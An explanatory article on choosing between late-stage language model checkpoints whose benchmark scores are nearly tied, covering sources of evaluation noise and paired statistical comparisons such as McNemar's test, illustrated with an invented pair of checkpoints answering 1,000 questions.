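# Choosing between model checkpoints whose benchmark scores are nearly tied

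## What are late-stage checkpoints, and why do several score almost the same?

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't have to start over after a crash, and so that they have several versions to choose from at the end. They usually pick one to release or train further, based largely on its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Late in training, several checkpoints often have average scores so close that another set of equally good questions might rank them differently.

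### How training leaves a series of checkpoints

At each training step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error on that batch, and adjusts the weight in that direction. The learning rate, a number the developers set, controls the size of the adjustment. Periodically, the program saves the weights to disk and then continues training.

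Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the smaller of which has 7 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), that model's published checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart, so there are well over a thousand of them. Apertus-8B, another open model, has a checkpoint about every 210 billion tokens, or some 70 in 15 trillion tokens. Disk space limits how many checkpoints can be kept. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) gives the size of one checkpoint of the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM as 329 gibibytes, so saving one every thousand steps of its 93,000-step run would take roughly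 30 tebibytes.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. These runs are much shorter, and developers save checkpoints more often. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied runs of 249 to 756 steps. They saved the weights every 25 steps and at the end, which left 10 to 31 candidate checkpoints per run.

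In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage also produces a series of checkpoints. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) covers 13 intermediate RL checkpoints between steps 50 and 1,375, plus the final one, for the reasoning version of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3.

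Candidates can also come from several runs. For the SFT stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran four copies of the training in parallel, each with a different learning rate, and then had to choose among the results. These checkpoints share a starting point but were trained separately, so there is less reason to expect them to agree than two neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

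### Why neighbours late in a run are alike

Late-stage checkpoints score almost the same partly because they share nearly all of their training. At the Olmo 3 spacing, the last two pretraining checkpoints differ by 4 billion tokens out of 5.9 trillion, less than 0.1% of the data used to train either one. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose last six checkpoints are even closer, at only 25 steps apart, and together span about 8 billion tokens.

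The learning rate also matters, because developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Olmo 3's schedule was designed to lower it to a tenth of its peak. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger reduction for Soofi S. The team held the rate at 0.001 for the first 20 trillion tokens, lowered it to 0.00001 over the next 5 trillion, kept it there for another 1.58 trillion, and then lowered it to zero over 0.3 trillion. A step at 0.00001 moves the weights roughly a hundredth as far as a step at 0.001. The team discarded the last stage because its checkpoints showed no clear benchmark gain over the stage before.

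File sizes give a rough measure of how the changes between checkpoints shrink during training. Ashok stored each checkpoint as a compressed record of its differences from the one before. For Pythia-70M, a small research model with 143 evenly spaced pairs of consecutive checkpoints, the record was 83.5 percent of the size of a full checkpoint at the start of the run and 51.6 percent at the end. The final figure overstates how much the model was still changing, because much of the record is the last few binary digits of each weight, which are close to random and hardly compress.

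In RL the differences are far smaller. For one run on a 1-billion-weight model, the same method needed 4.5 percent of the full size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why. Models usually run on weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. RL needs a very low learning rate to stay stable, typically around 0.000003, and at that rate most single-step changes are rounded away. Nearly every weight gets a small update at every step, but about 99 percent of the 16-bit values are unchanged after one step, and more than 98 percent after eight. The training program also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which the small updates add up until some are large enough to change the 16-bit values. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar result for the 8-billion-weight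 Qwen3, where 1.27 percent of the weights that changed in the 32-bit copy during one step also changed in the 16-bit version.

These figures cover one or a few steps, but developers often choose between checkpoints that are dozens or hundreds of steps apart. The evidence for a whole RL stage is less settled. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that RL left 68.5 to 96 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 percent for SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) later used a method better suited to 16-bit rounding and confirmed that RL changes fewer weights than SFT, but it found lower shares of unchanged weights in recent models, 36.3 percent in one case.

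Checkpoints with similar weights can still give different answers, because when a model is evenly balanced between two answers, a tiny shift can change which one it gives. Even so, benchmark scores seem to settle as the learning rate falls. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compared single pretraining checkpoints with weighted averages of several recent ones on 12 benchmarks. The averages scored 2 to 4 points higher while the learning rate was steady, but by the end of the final decay the scores were nearly the same. This is probably because averaging cancels out the back-and-forth movement of single checkpoints, and little of that movement remained by the end.

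Late training can still improve a model substantially over many steps, even when neighbouring checkpoints differ by too little to notice. The RL stage of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 75.9 to 88.2. Ettinger and colleagues also extended the larger model's RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 and found that its performance had still not levelled off.

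### Two checkpoints and 1,000 questions

We will use one invented example throughout. Two late checkpoints from the same training run, A and B, each answer the same 1,000 questions once. A gets 712 right and B gets 700.

A's observed score is therefore 71.2 percent, which describes only the answers it gave to these questions. A developer wants to know A's true score, the average it would get over all questions of this kind and all the answers it might give to them. Nobody can measure that directly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) proposes treating the benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "question universe" and using the observed average to estimate the average in that universe.

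The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the value it estimates. For a share of right answers *p* on *n* unrelated questions, with one answer to each, the formula is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.712 × 0.288/1,000) ≈ 0.0143,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The number of questions sits under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

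A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score. For A, that is 68.4 to 74.0 percent. The 95 percent means that if one drew many fresh sets of 1,000 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true score.

Suppose the developers had set a target of 69 percent before the evaluation and now want to know whether A has beaten it. A significance test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, in this case that A's true score is exactly 69 percent. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of an observed score at least as far from 69 as A's. A's score is 2.2 points away, about one and a half standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one evaluation in eight. Most researchers look for a p-value below 0.05 by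 convention, so they would not conclude that A had beaten the target. The 0.13 is not the probability that A's true score is 69 percent, because the calculation assumes that score from the start.

B's 70.0 percent lies well inside A's interval, but this doesn't show that the two are indistinguishable, because the interval describes only A's score. The difference between the scores has its own standard error, which would be about 2.0 points if A and B had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions. It is usually smaller when they answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. How much smaller depends on how often just one of the two is right.

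From here on, two checkpoints are "nearly tied" if the observed difference between their scores is no larger than about its own standard error. A and B qualify by the separate-sets figure, since their scores differ by 1.2 points and the standard error is 2.0.

Gaps this small are common. Xu, Li and Salas (2026) write in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* that differences among late-stage checkpoints are often small relative to evaluation noise. In the SFT runs of Chang and colleagues, the best checkpoint typically scored 3.5 points above the worst, but on average only 0.97 points above the last. One of their benchmarks has 500 questions, which gives a single score near 70 percent a standard error of about 2 points. Droste and colleagues compared the checkpoint they had picked for Soofi S with averages of the weights of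 late checkpoints. The picked checkpoint and eight such averages all scored within 0.28 points of one another on the English benchmarks and within 0.24 on the German ones. The average with the best overall rank scored slightly higher than the picked checkpoint in German (80.34 against 80.10) and slightly lower in English (77.28 against 77.39), and the team kept its original choice.

### Three questions that people run together

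A developer comparing scores of 712 and 700 may want to know which checkpoint to keep, whether A is really better than B, or what score to announce for the checkpoint they keep. People often answer all three questions by pointing to the higher number.

Somebody has to choose a checkpoint even when the data are inconclusive. If A and B cost the same to run and nothing else separates them, it is sensible to keep A even if it leads by only one question, because A is at least as good a guess as B. A wrong guess matters little when the two checkpoints have nearly equal true scores. Evidence from outside the benchmark can also be a proper basis for the choice. *Paritok-4B* (2026) compares the last five SFT checkpoints of a model that shortens the input to coding agents, using 100 test items. It reports that anyone repeating the comparison would pick the checkpoint from step 2,200. The developers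 released step 2,000 instead, partly because it was the only one that had passed all four of their trials on real workloads.

The claim that checkpoint A is better than checkpoint B is about their true scores, so supporting it requires an estimate of the difference and of that estimate's uncertainty. If a test doesn't detect a difference, the checkpoints may still differ, so Chang and colleagues treat any interval that includes zero as inconclusive.

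*ThinkBit* (2026), which studies low-precision versions of the Qwen3 models, selects between candidates by having each answer 313 mathematics problems four times. If a test on the differences gives a p-value below 0.05, the rule keeps the higher scorer; otherwise it keeps the smaller file. In one comparison, the scores were 28.8 and 27.6 percent, the same 1.2-point gap as between A and B. The p-value was 0.37, so the rule kept the lower scorer, which had the smaller file. That was a reasonable choice for someone who values a small file, and it didn't require believing that the lower scorer was the better model, or even an equally good one.

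A's 71.2 percent would be a fair estimate of its true score if the developers had chosen A before seeing any results. But they chose it because it scored highest, and the highest-scoring checkpoint has probably had some luck with the questions. A fair estimate therefore requires questions that weren't used to make the choice. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), each SFT run produced 16 checkpoints of an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest success rate on 96 games, played eight times each, and then reported its score on 134 other games.

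## Why does a checkpoint's score change when its ability has not?

Checkpoint A got 712 of 1,000 questions right. If its developers repeated the test without changing the weights, A would probably get a slightly different score, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A different set of 1,000 questions would tend to change the score more. A new prompt, a stricter marking program or a slower computer could change it too. Some of these changes affect checkpoints A and B about equally and barely alter the gap between them, while others can reverse it.

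### The questions drawn and the answers given

Suppose A always gets 53.2 percent of the questions in the question universe right, never gets 10.8 percent right, and has an even chance on the remaining 36 percent. Its true score is then 71.2 percent. It might score higher in one evaluation because the benchmark happens to include many of the questions it always gets right, or because more than half of its even-chance answers are right.

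The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, separates these two kinds of luck. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Write *pᵢ* for A's chance of getting question *i* right, and *P* for the average of those chances, which is A's true score. Then

variance of one result = variance of *pᵢ* across questions + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The first term on the right is the question-sampling variance, which would be zero if every question were equally hard for A. The second is the answer-sampling variance. Questions that A always or never gets right add nothing to it, and questions that A has an even chance of getting right add the most.

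The first term equals the average of *pᵢ*² minus *P*², and the second equals *P* minus the average of *pᵢ*². Adding them cancels the average of *pᵢ*² and leaves *P*(1 − *P*). The standard-error formula for A had the same expression under its square root, so A's standard error of 1.4 points already included both kinds of noise.

In the example, the answer-sampling variance is 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.090. The total variance is 0.712 × 0.288 = 0.205, which leaves 0.115 for question sampling. Dividing each variance by 1,000 and taking the square root gives standard errors of 0.95 points for answer sampling, 1.07 for question sampling and 1.43 for both together. The combined standard error is less than the sum of the other two because only the variances add. Someone who reran the same 1,000 questions many times would see only the 0.95 points from answer sampling.

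Making A's answers repeatable doesn't reduce the total variance if its true score stays the same. If A gave the same answer to a question every time, each *pᵢ* would be 0 or 1 and the answer-sampling variance would be zero. The total would still be 0.205, all of it from question sampling.

For two checkpoints that answer the same questions, with chances *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* on question *i*, the corresponding formula is

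variance of the difference = variance of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) across questions + average of *aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*) + average of *bᵢ*(1 − *bᵢ*).

A hard question usually lowers both checkpoints' chances of answering correctly, so much of the question-sampling noise cancels in the difference between their scores. The answer-sampling noise remains because each checkpoint's answers are sampled independently. If B had the same chances as A on every question, the first term would be zero and the other two would add up to 0.18, for a standard error of 1.34 points. The checkpoints' true scores would be identical, but their measured scores would still differ by at least 1.2 points in more than a third of evaluations.

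### How large each part is

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured question-sampling noise ("data noise" in the paper) and answer-sampling noise ("prediction noise") on many benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, answer-sampling noise usually accounted for more of the noise in the difference between their scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the question-sampling standard error was typically less than half the answer-sampling standard error.

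Which kind of noise is larger depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most probable one. At the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1, answer-sampling noise tended to be larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, answer-sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise at 0.2, but the total was similar at both. A low temperature pushes each *pᵢ* towards 0 or 1, so chance differences in the answers become stable disagreements about particular questions.

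Wang also found that when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to the standard error of one model's score. This is because most of a model's chances of answering correctly, *pᵢ*, are near 0 or 1. For the distribution Wang fitted to the data, Beta(*P*, 1 − *P*), the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is exactly half of *P*(1 − *P*). If two models have the same chances on every question, the question-sampling part of the variance of their difference is zero. The answer-sampling parts, one from each model, then add up to *P*(1 − *P*), which is the variance for one model.

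For A and B, the rule gives about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 if they had answered separate sets of questions. Their gap of 1.2 points is still smaller than 1.4.

The rule underestimates the noise in the score difference on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because their answers there behave as if they were unrelated. All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers for correctness, and the analysis leaves out the extra noise from groups of related questions within a benchmark.

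Checkpoints from the same training run may show answer-sampling noise even more clearly. Wang examined two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. The standard error of the score difference from question sampling was about a sixth of that from answer sampling. Developers can reduce answer-sampling noise by averaging scores over repeated answers, without writing new questions.

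### Answers still vary at temperature 0

A model's benchmark score can change between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token and so should, in theory, give the same answer every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. They collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

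These figures are close to what Wang's distribution predicts, which is an answer-sampling standard error of 1.6 points for an agent that solves half of 500 problems. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that the variation between runs never fell when the temperature was lowered to 0, and sometimes rose.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this affects a model's answers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce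 slightly different probabilities at different times.

Usually this has no visible effect, but it can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one set-up. On another, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 percent to 46.64. After one different word, the rest of a long answer can also differ.

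Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500. Two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning varied less, with standard deviations of just under 2 points on AIME'24 and just under 1 point on MATH500. With 32-bit arithmetic, the reasoning model's standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

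The two sources disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines replies that the calculations a model uses to produce text don't depend on which thread finishes first, and that the same batch gives identical results every time. If so, developers who control their own machines and fix the batches can make a run exactly repeatable. But their batch size would still be one of several equally reasonable choices, and A might have gotten 709 answers right with a different one.

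### Movement between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate from step to step during training, even without lasting improvement. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points.

To see whether this movement resembled other kinds of training luck, the team trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each. Ten differed only in the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights, and ten only in the order of the training data. For each benchmark, the team measured step-to-step noise as the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores divided by their average. They compared this with the variation between seeds and between data orders, which they calculated after averaging several late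 checkpoints of each run. Across benchmarks, step-to-step noise correlated with seed noise (*R*² = 0.82), data-order noise (*R*² = 0.86) and the movement over the whole training run (*R*² = 0.95). An *R*² of 1 would mean that a straight line could predict either quantity perfectly from the other.

The high figures mean that the same benchmarks tend to be noisy by each measure. The amounts of noise may still differ, so a developer can't estimate the effect of a new seed directly from the last few checkpoints. Step-to-step noise is appealing because measuring it takes almost no compute, whereas measuring seed noise requires training the model again.

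Heineman and colleagues also measured step-to-step noise in four sizes of the open model OLMo 2, using 30 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
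| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

For a model averaging 70 percent on GSM8K, a standard deviation of 2.4 percent of the average score is about 1.7 points. A handful of checkpoints gives only a rough estimate of such figures. For the 7-billion-weight model, it took 20 checkpoints to get reliably within 20 percent of the full 30-checkpoint value on most benchmarks. If the model is still improving, the calculation also counts that improvement as noise.

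Adding questions may not help much with this kind of noise. A set of more than 30,000 machine-written questions was noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than a 300-question subset of ARC Easy. Wang's analysis suggests that this is because a change in training can shift the answers to many questions together, whereas answer sampling affects each question separately, so its effects tend to average out over a large benchmark.

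For a developer choosing a checkpoint, some of the step-to-step movement in scores is real. Each checkpoint has fixed weights and its own true score, so a developer who picks one that is truly half a point better than its neighbours keeps that half point. For someone comparing two training recipes, as Heineman and colleagues were, the same half point is luck that another run would probably not repeat.

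### Prompts, graders and machines

Other test conditions can add a fixed bias, an error that stays the same across repeated evaluations. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove it. If the bias is the same for A and B, it cancels out in the difference between their scores, but both reported scores are still wrong.

Suppose a marking program accepts an answer only if the letter is in brackets. If both checkpoints leave out the brackets in 2 percent of their otherwise correct answers, both lose about 1.4 points and the gap hardly changes. If only B leaves them out, it loses about 1.4 points, which is more than the whole gap between the two. This makes B a worse model only if its users need the brackets.

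The effect of a new prompt can be hard to tell from random error. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The programs used different instructions, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by a similar amount. Such variation is to be expected, because one score near 77 percent on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points.

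Test conditions matter more for agents. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found that some companies hosting open models returned errors or cut answers off early. An evaluation that counts these failures as wrong answers partly measures the hosting service. If developers tested checkpoint A on Monday and checkpoint B during an outage on Tuesday, the outage would bias only B's score.

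Some benchmarks use a second model to grade answers or to play a customer talking to the agent being tested. Epoch AI reports that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect. A judge can add random error if it grades the same answer differently from one time to the next. It can also be biased, for example toward long answers, and that bias would not cancel out if one checkpoint wrote longer answers than the other.

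Computing resources can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) describes experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer. The score differed by 6 points between the machines with the most and least resources (p < 0.01). Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent at the tasks' stated resource requirements to 2.1 percent at triple those requirements, and to 0.5 percent on the machines with the most resources. The change in score from tripling the resources was within the noise (p = 0.40). ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the same experiments, adds that resources beyond the threefold level helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed, so the score then depended partly on the machine.

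Limits on time and output hurt a model that writes at length more than a brief one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resources and allows eight hours for every task, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Such limits could likewise hurt the later of two RL checkpoints more if it has learned to write longer answers.

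Faulty tasks can also produce a bias that is mostly, but not entirely, shared. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left the ranking nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). This is reassuring for agents whose scores are far apart but less so for near ties, because with 19 agents and no tied ranks, a correlation of 0.958 means at least one agent moved two or more places.

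Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing all candidates with the same prompt, judge, software and machines. They still need to check whether technical failures or cut-off answers occur more often with one candidate than another.

### Noise floors that leave out the questions

Some researchers set a noise floor, a size below which they ignore differences between scores. If they base it on how much the score moves between neighbouring checkpoints or repeated runs, it leaves out how much the result would have changed with other questions, because all of those scores come from the same questions.

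*ItColBERT* (Nello, 2026) describes a search model for Italian and reports the scores of three neighbouring checkpoints on one test of 200 queries. They scored 0.2982, 0.2992 and 0.3011 on nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the first ten results put relevant documents near the top. Nello took the range, 0.0030, as a working floor and treated smaller differences on this test as "not results". Nello also estimated that the standard error of one score on the 200 queries is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, about seven to ten times the floor.

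Another comparison in the same report shows that a difference well above this floor can still be due to chance. On the same 200 queries, ItColBERT scored 0.0150 higher than a larger model, jina-colbert-v2. That difference is five times the floor, yet a test on the query-by-query differences gave a p-value of 0.51. Nello runs such a test for every comparison rather than relying on the floor alone. According to the report, the floor covers only movement at the end of one run, and variation between seeds is certainly larger.

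The right measure for comparing neighbouring checkpoints is the standard error of the difference between their scores, not that of a single score. The checkpoints probably return very similar results for most queries, so the standard error of the difference should be well below 0.02. Calculating it requires the scores on each query, not just the three averages.

Repeated runs on the same questions also fail to show how much a score depends on which questions were chosen. If A answered its 1,000 questions a hundred times, the average would settle very close to A's expected score on those questions. In the invented example, that would still typically be about 1.07 points from its true score. Comparing only the total scores of the runs is also an inefficient way to measure answer-sampling noise. In a simulation with five runs of 100 questions, Wang got a far more precise estimate by calculating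 the variation on each question and then averaging.

The variation in scores between training seeds can be smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds. On ARC Challenge, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.80 points, while the average 95 percent interval for one model extended 2.74 points either way, which implies a standard error of 1.4. On HumanEval, the standard deviation was 1.11 points and the interval extended 3.98 points either way. Madaan and colleagues suggested that the smaller seed figure was closer to what developers need when comparing two mixes of training data. This is reasonable because both models answer the same questions, so some of the question-sampling noise cancels, but the seed figure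 also leaves out the noise that doesn't cancel.

A noise floor estimated from a training curve can be nearly right when most of the noise comes from sampling answers, as in Wang's two SWE-bench Verified runs. Nello's search model, by contrast, ranks documents by a fixed calculation instead of sampling words, so its curve shows almost none of the noise that matters for a comparison on 200 queries.

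## How can two checkpoints be compared on the same questions?

Checkpoints A and B answered the same 1,000 questions, so their developers can compare them question by question as well as by their totals of 712 and 700. Suppose the full results are these:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 52 | 712 |
| A wrong | 40 | 248 | 288 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The two checkpoints are both right or both wrong on 908 questions. On the other 92, called discordant, only one checkpoint is right. A is right on 52 of these and B on 40, which accounts for A's whole lead of 12.

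### Why two separate error bars are the wrong comparison

A's 95 percent interval runs from 68.4 to 74.0 percent and B's from 67.2 to 72.8. This overlap does not rule out a significant difference, though many readers would conclude that it does. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this inference among 25 common mistakes. In its example, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03.

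The overlap rule is too strict because it allows for both scores being wrong by their full margin of error in opposite directions, which is much less likely than either error alone. The intervals for A and B would stop overlapping only if the scores were about 5.7 points apart, but a gap of 4.0 points would be significant if the checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions.

A gap of about 1.9 points is enough here, instead of 4.0, because A and B answered the same questions and some of the noise cancels.

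### The standard error of a paired difference

Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let *dᵢ* be A's result on question *i* minus B's. It is 1 on 52 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.012, or 1.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating these differences as a single sample:

standard error = √(variance of *dᵢ*/*n*).

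The variance of *dᵢ* is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. The square of *dᵢ* is 1 on every discordant question and 0 elsewhere, so the variance is 0.092 − 0.012² ≈ 0.0919. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0096, or 0.96 percentage points.

The two checkpoints' separate variances lead to the same figure. On any question, the distance of *dᵢ* from its average is A's distance from its own average minus B's. Squaring this and averaging over the questions gives

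variance of the difference = variance of A's results + variance of B's results − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is the average product of the two distances, and it is positive when A and B tend to succeed on the same questions. For right-or-wrong results, it equals the share of questions that both get right minus the product of their scores, here 0.660 − 0.712 × 0.700 ≈ 0.162. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 498 questions instead of 660, and the covariance would be about zero. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances gives a variance of the difference of 0.205 + 0.210 − 0.323 = 0.092. Without the covariance, the variance would be 0.415 and the standard error 2.0 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 4.5 times as many questions to be as precise as the paired one.

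The covariance reflects only shared difficulty, so the 0.96 points still include the answer-sampling noise.

Wang's rule of thumb gave a higher standard error for this pair, about 1.4 points, which would correspond to about 205 discordant questions. A and B have only 92. Closely related models can disagree this little if their answers don't vary much from run to run. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and altered versions of it on 25,282 questions. Rerunning the unaltered model changed whether its answer was correct on 1.3 percent of questions. Storing some of its intermediate calculations in a less precise 8-bit format did so on 9.0 percent.

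For A and B, the 95 percent interval for the difference is 1.2 ± 1.96 × 0.96, or −0.7 to 3.1 points. The difference is *z* = 1.25 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.21. The data are compatible with anything from B being slightly better to A being 3 points better, but they count against B being 2 points better or A being 4 points better. The result applies to questions of the same kind, with the same prompt and marking program. It also assumes that the developers decided to compare A and B before seeing the scores. If these were the two highest scorers out of thirty, the comparison would need a correction, which a later section covers.

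The two averages alone are not enough to calculate the paired standard error. The next table shows three ways scores of 712 and 700 could arise. The p-values come from the exact McNemar test described below.

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.0005 |
| 52 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 212 | 200 | 2.03 | 0.59 |

In the first row, B gets no question right that A gets wrong, and A's lead of 12 questions is strong evidence that A is better, but the same lead is almost no evidence in the last row. Developers should therefore save each checkpoint's result on every question. Miller also asks that technical reports give the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' results, since most readers never see the individual answers.

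Wang gives an example of what reports lose by leaving out paired comparisons. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two models scoring around 50 percent must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to give a p-value below 0.05. For a typical pair of models, a paired test requires a difference of about 8 points.

### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician McNemar proposed a test that uses only the discordant questions, those that exactly one checkpoint answers correctly. Each checkpoint's true score is the probability that both are right plus the probability that only that checkpoint is right. The first probability is the same for A and B, so their true scores are equal exactly when A is as likely as B to be the only one that is right.

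The exact version of the test treats each discordant question as the toss of a fair coin:

1. Set aside the 908 questions on which the checkpoints agree.
2. Assume that the true scores are equal, so that A's wins on the other 92 questions behave like heads in 92 fair tosses. The expected number is 46, with a standard deviation of √92/2 ≈ 4.8.
3. Calculate the probability of 52 or more heads, which is 0.126.
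4. Double it, because 52 or more wins for B would have been just as surprising. The p-value is 0.25.

A would have needed to win at least 56 of the 92 for a p-value below 0.05.

Kübler and colleagues skip the doubling because they only want to know whether a model has become worse. That is reasonable if a developer decided in advance to check only whether a new checkpoint is worse than the current one. A developer who would have kept whichever checkpoint scored higher should use the doubled value.

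The exact test never reports a false difference more often than its stated rate, but it can be too strict. With five discordant questions, its p-value stays above 0.05 even if A wins them all. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often several versions of the test report a false difference, using 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a stated rate of 5 percent, the exact test averaged only 2.0 percent. A variant called the mid-p test averaged 3.5 percent and never exceeded 5. The version based on the normal curve averaged 4.3 percent and exceeded 5 in 29 percent of the scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4.

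The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For A and B, that means subtracting the probability of exactly 52 heads, 0.038, from 0.251, which leaves 0.21. The normal version uses

*z* = (52 − 40)/√(52 + 40) ≈ 1.25

and also gives 0.21. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test, whereas Kübler and colleagues recommend it. The choice matters less when there are many discordant questions. With 92 of them, the exact test reports a false difference 4.7 percent of the time, close to the intended 5. The mid-p test is a good default, and the exact test suits someone who needs a guarantee about false alarms.

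*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of 268 research questions that involve calculation, uses McNemar's test to compare every pair of models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1 percent and Gemini Flash scored 18.4 percent. The test gave a p-value of 0.243, so the difference in scores isn't enough to tell which model is better.

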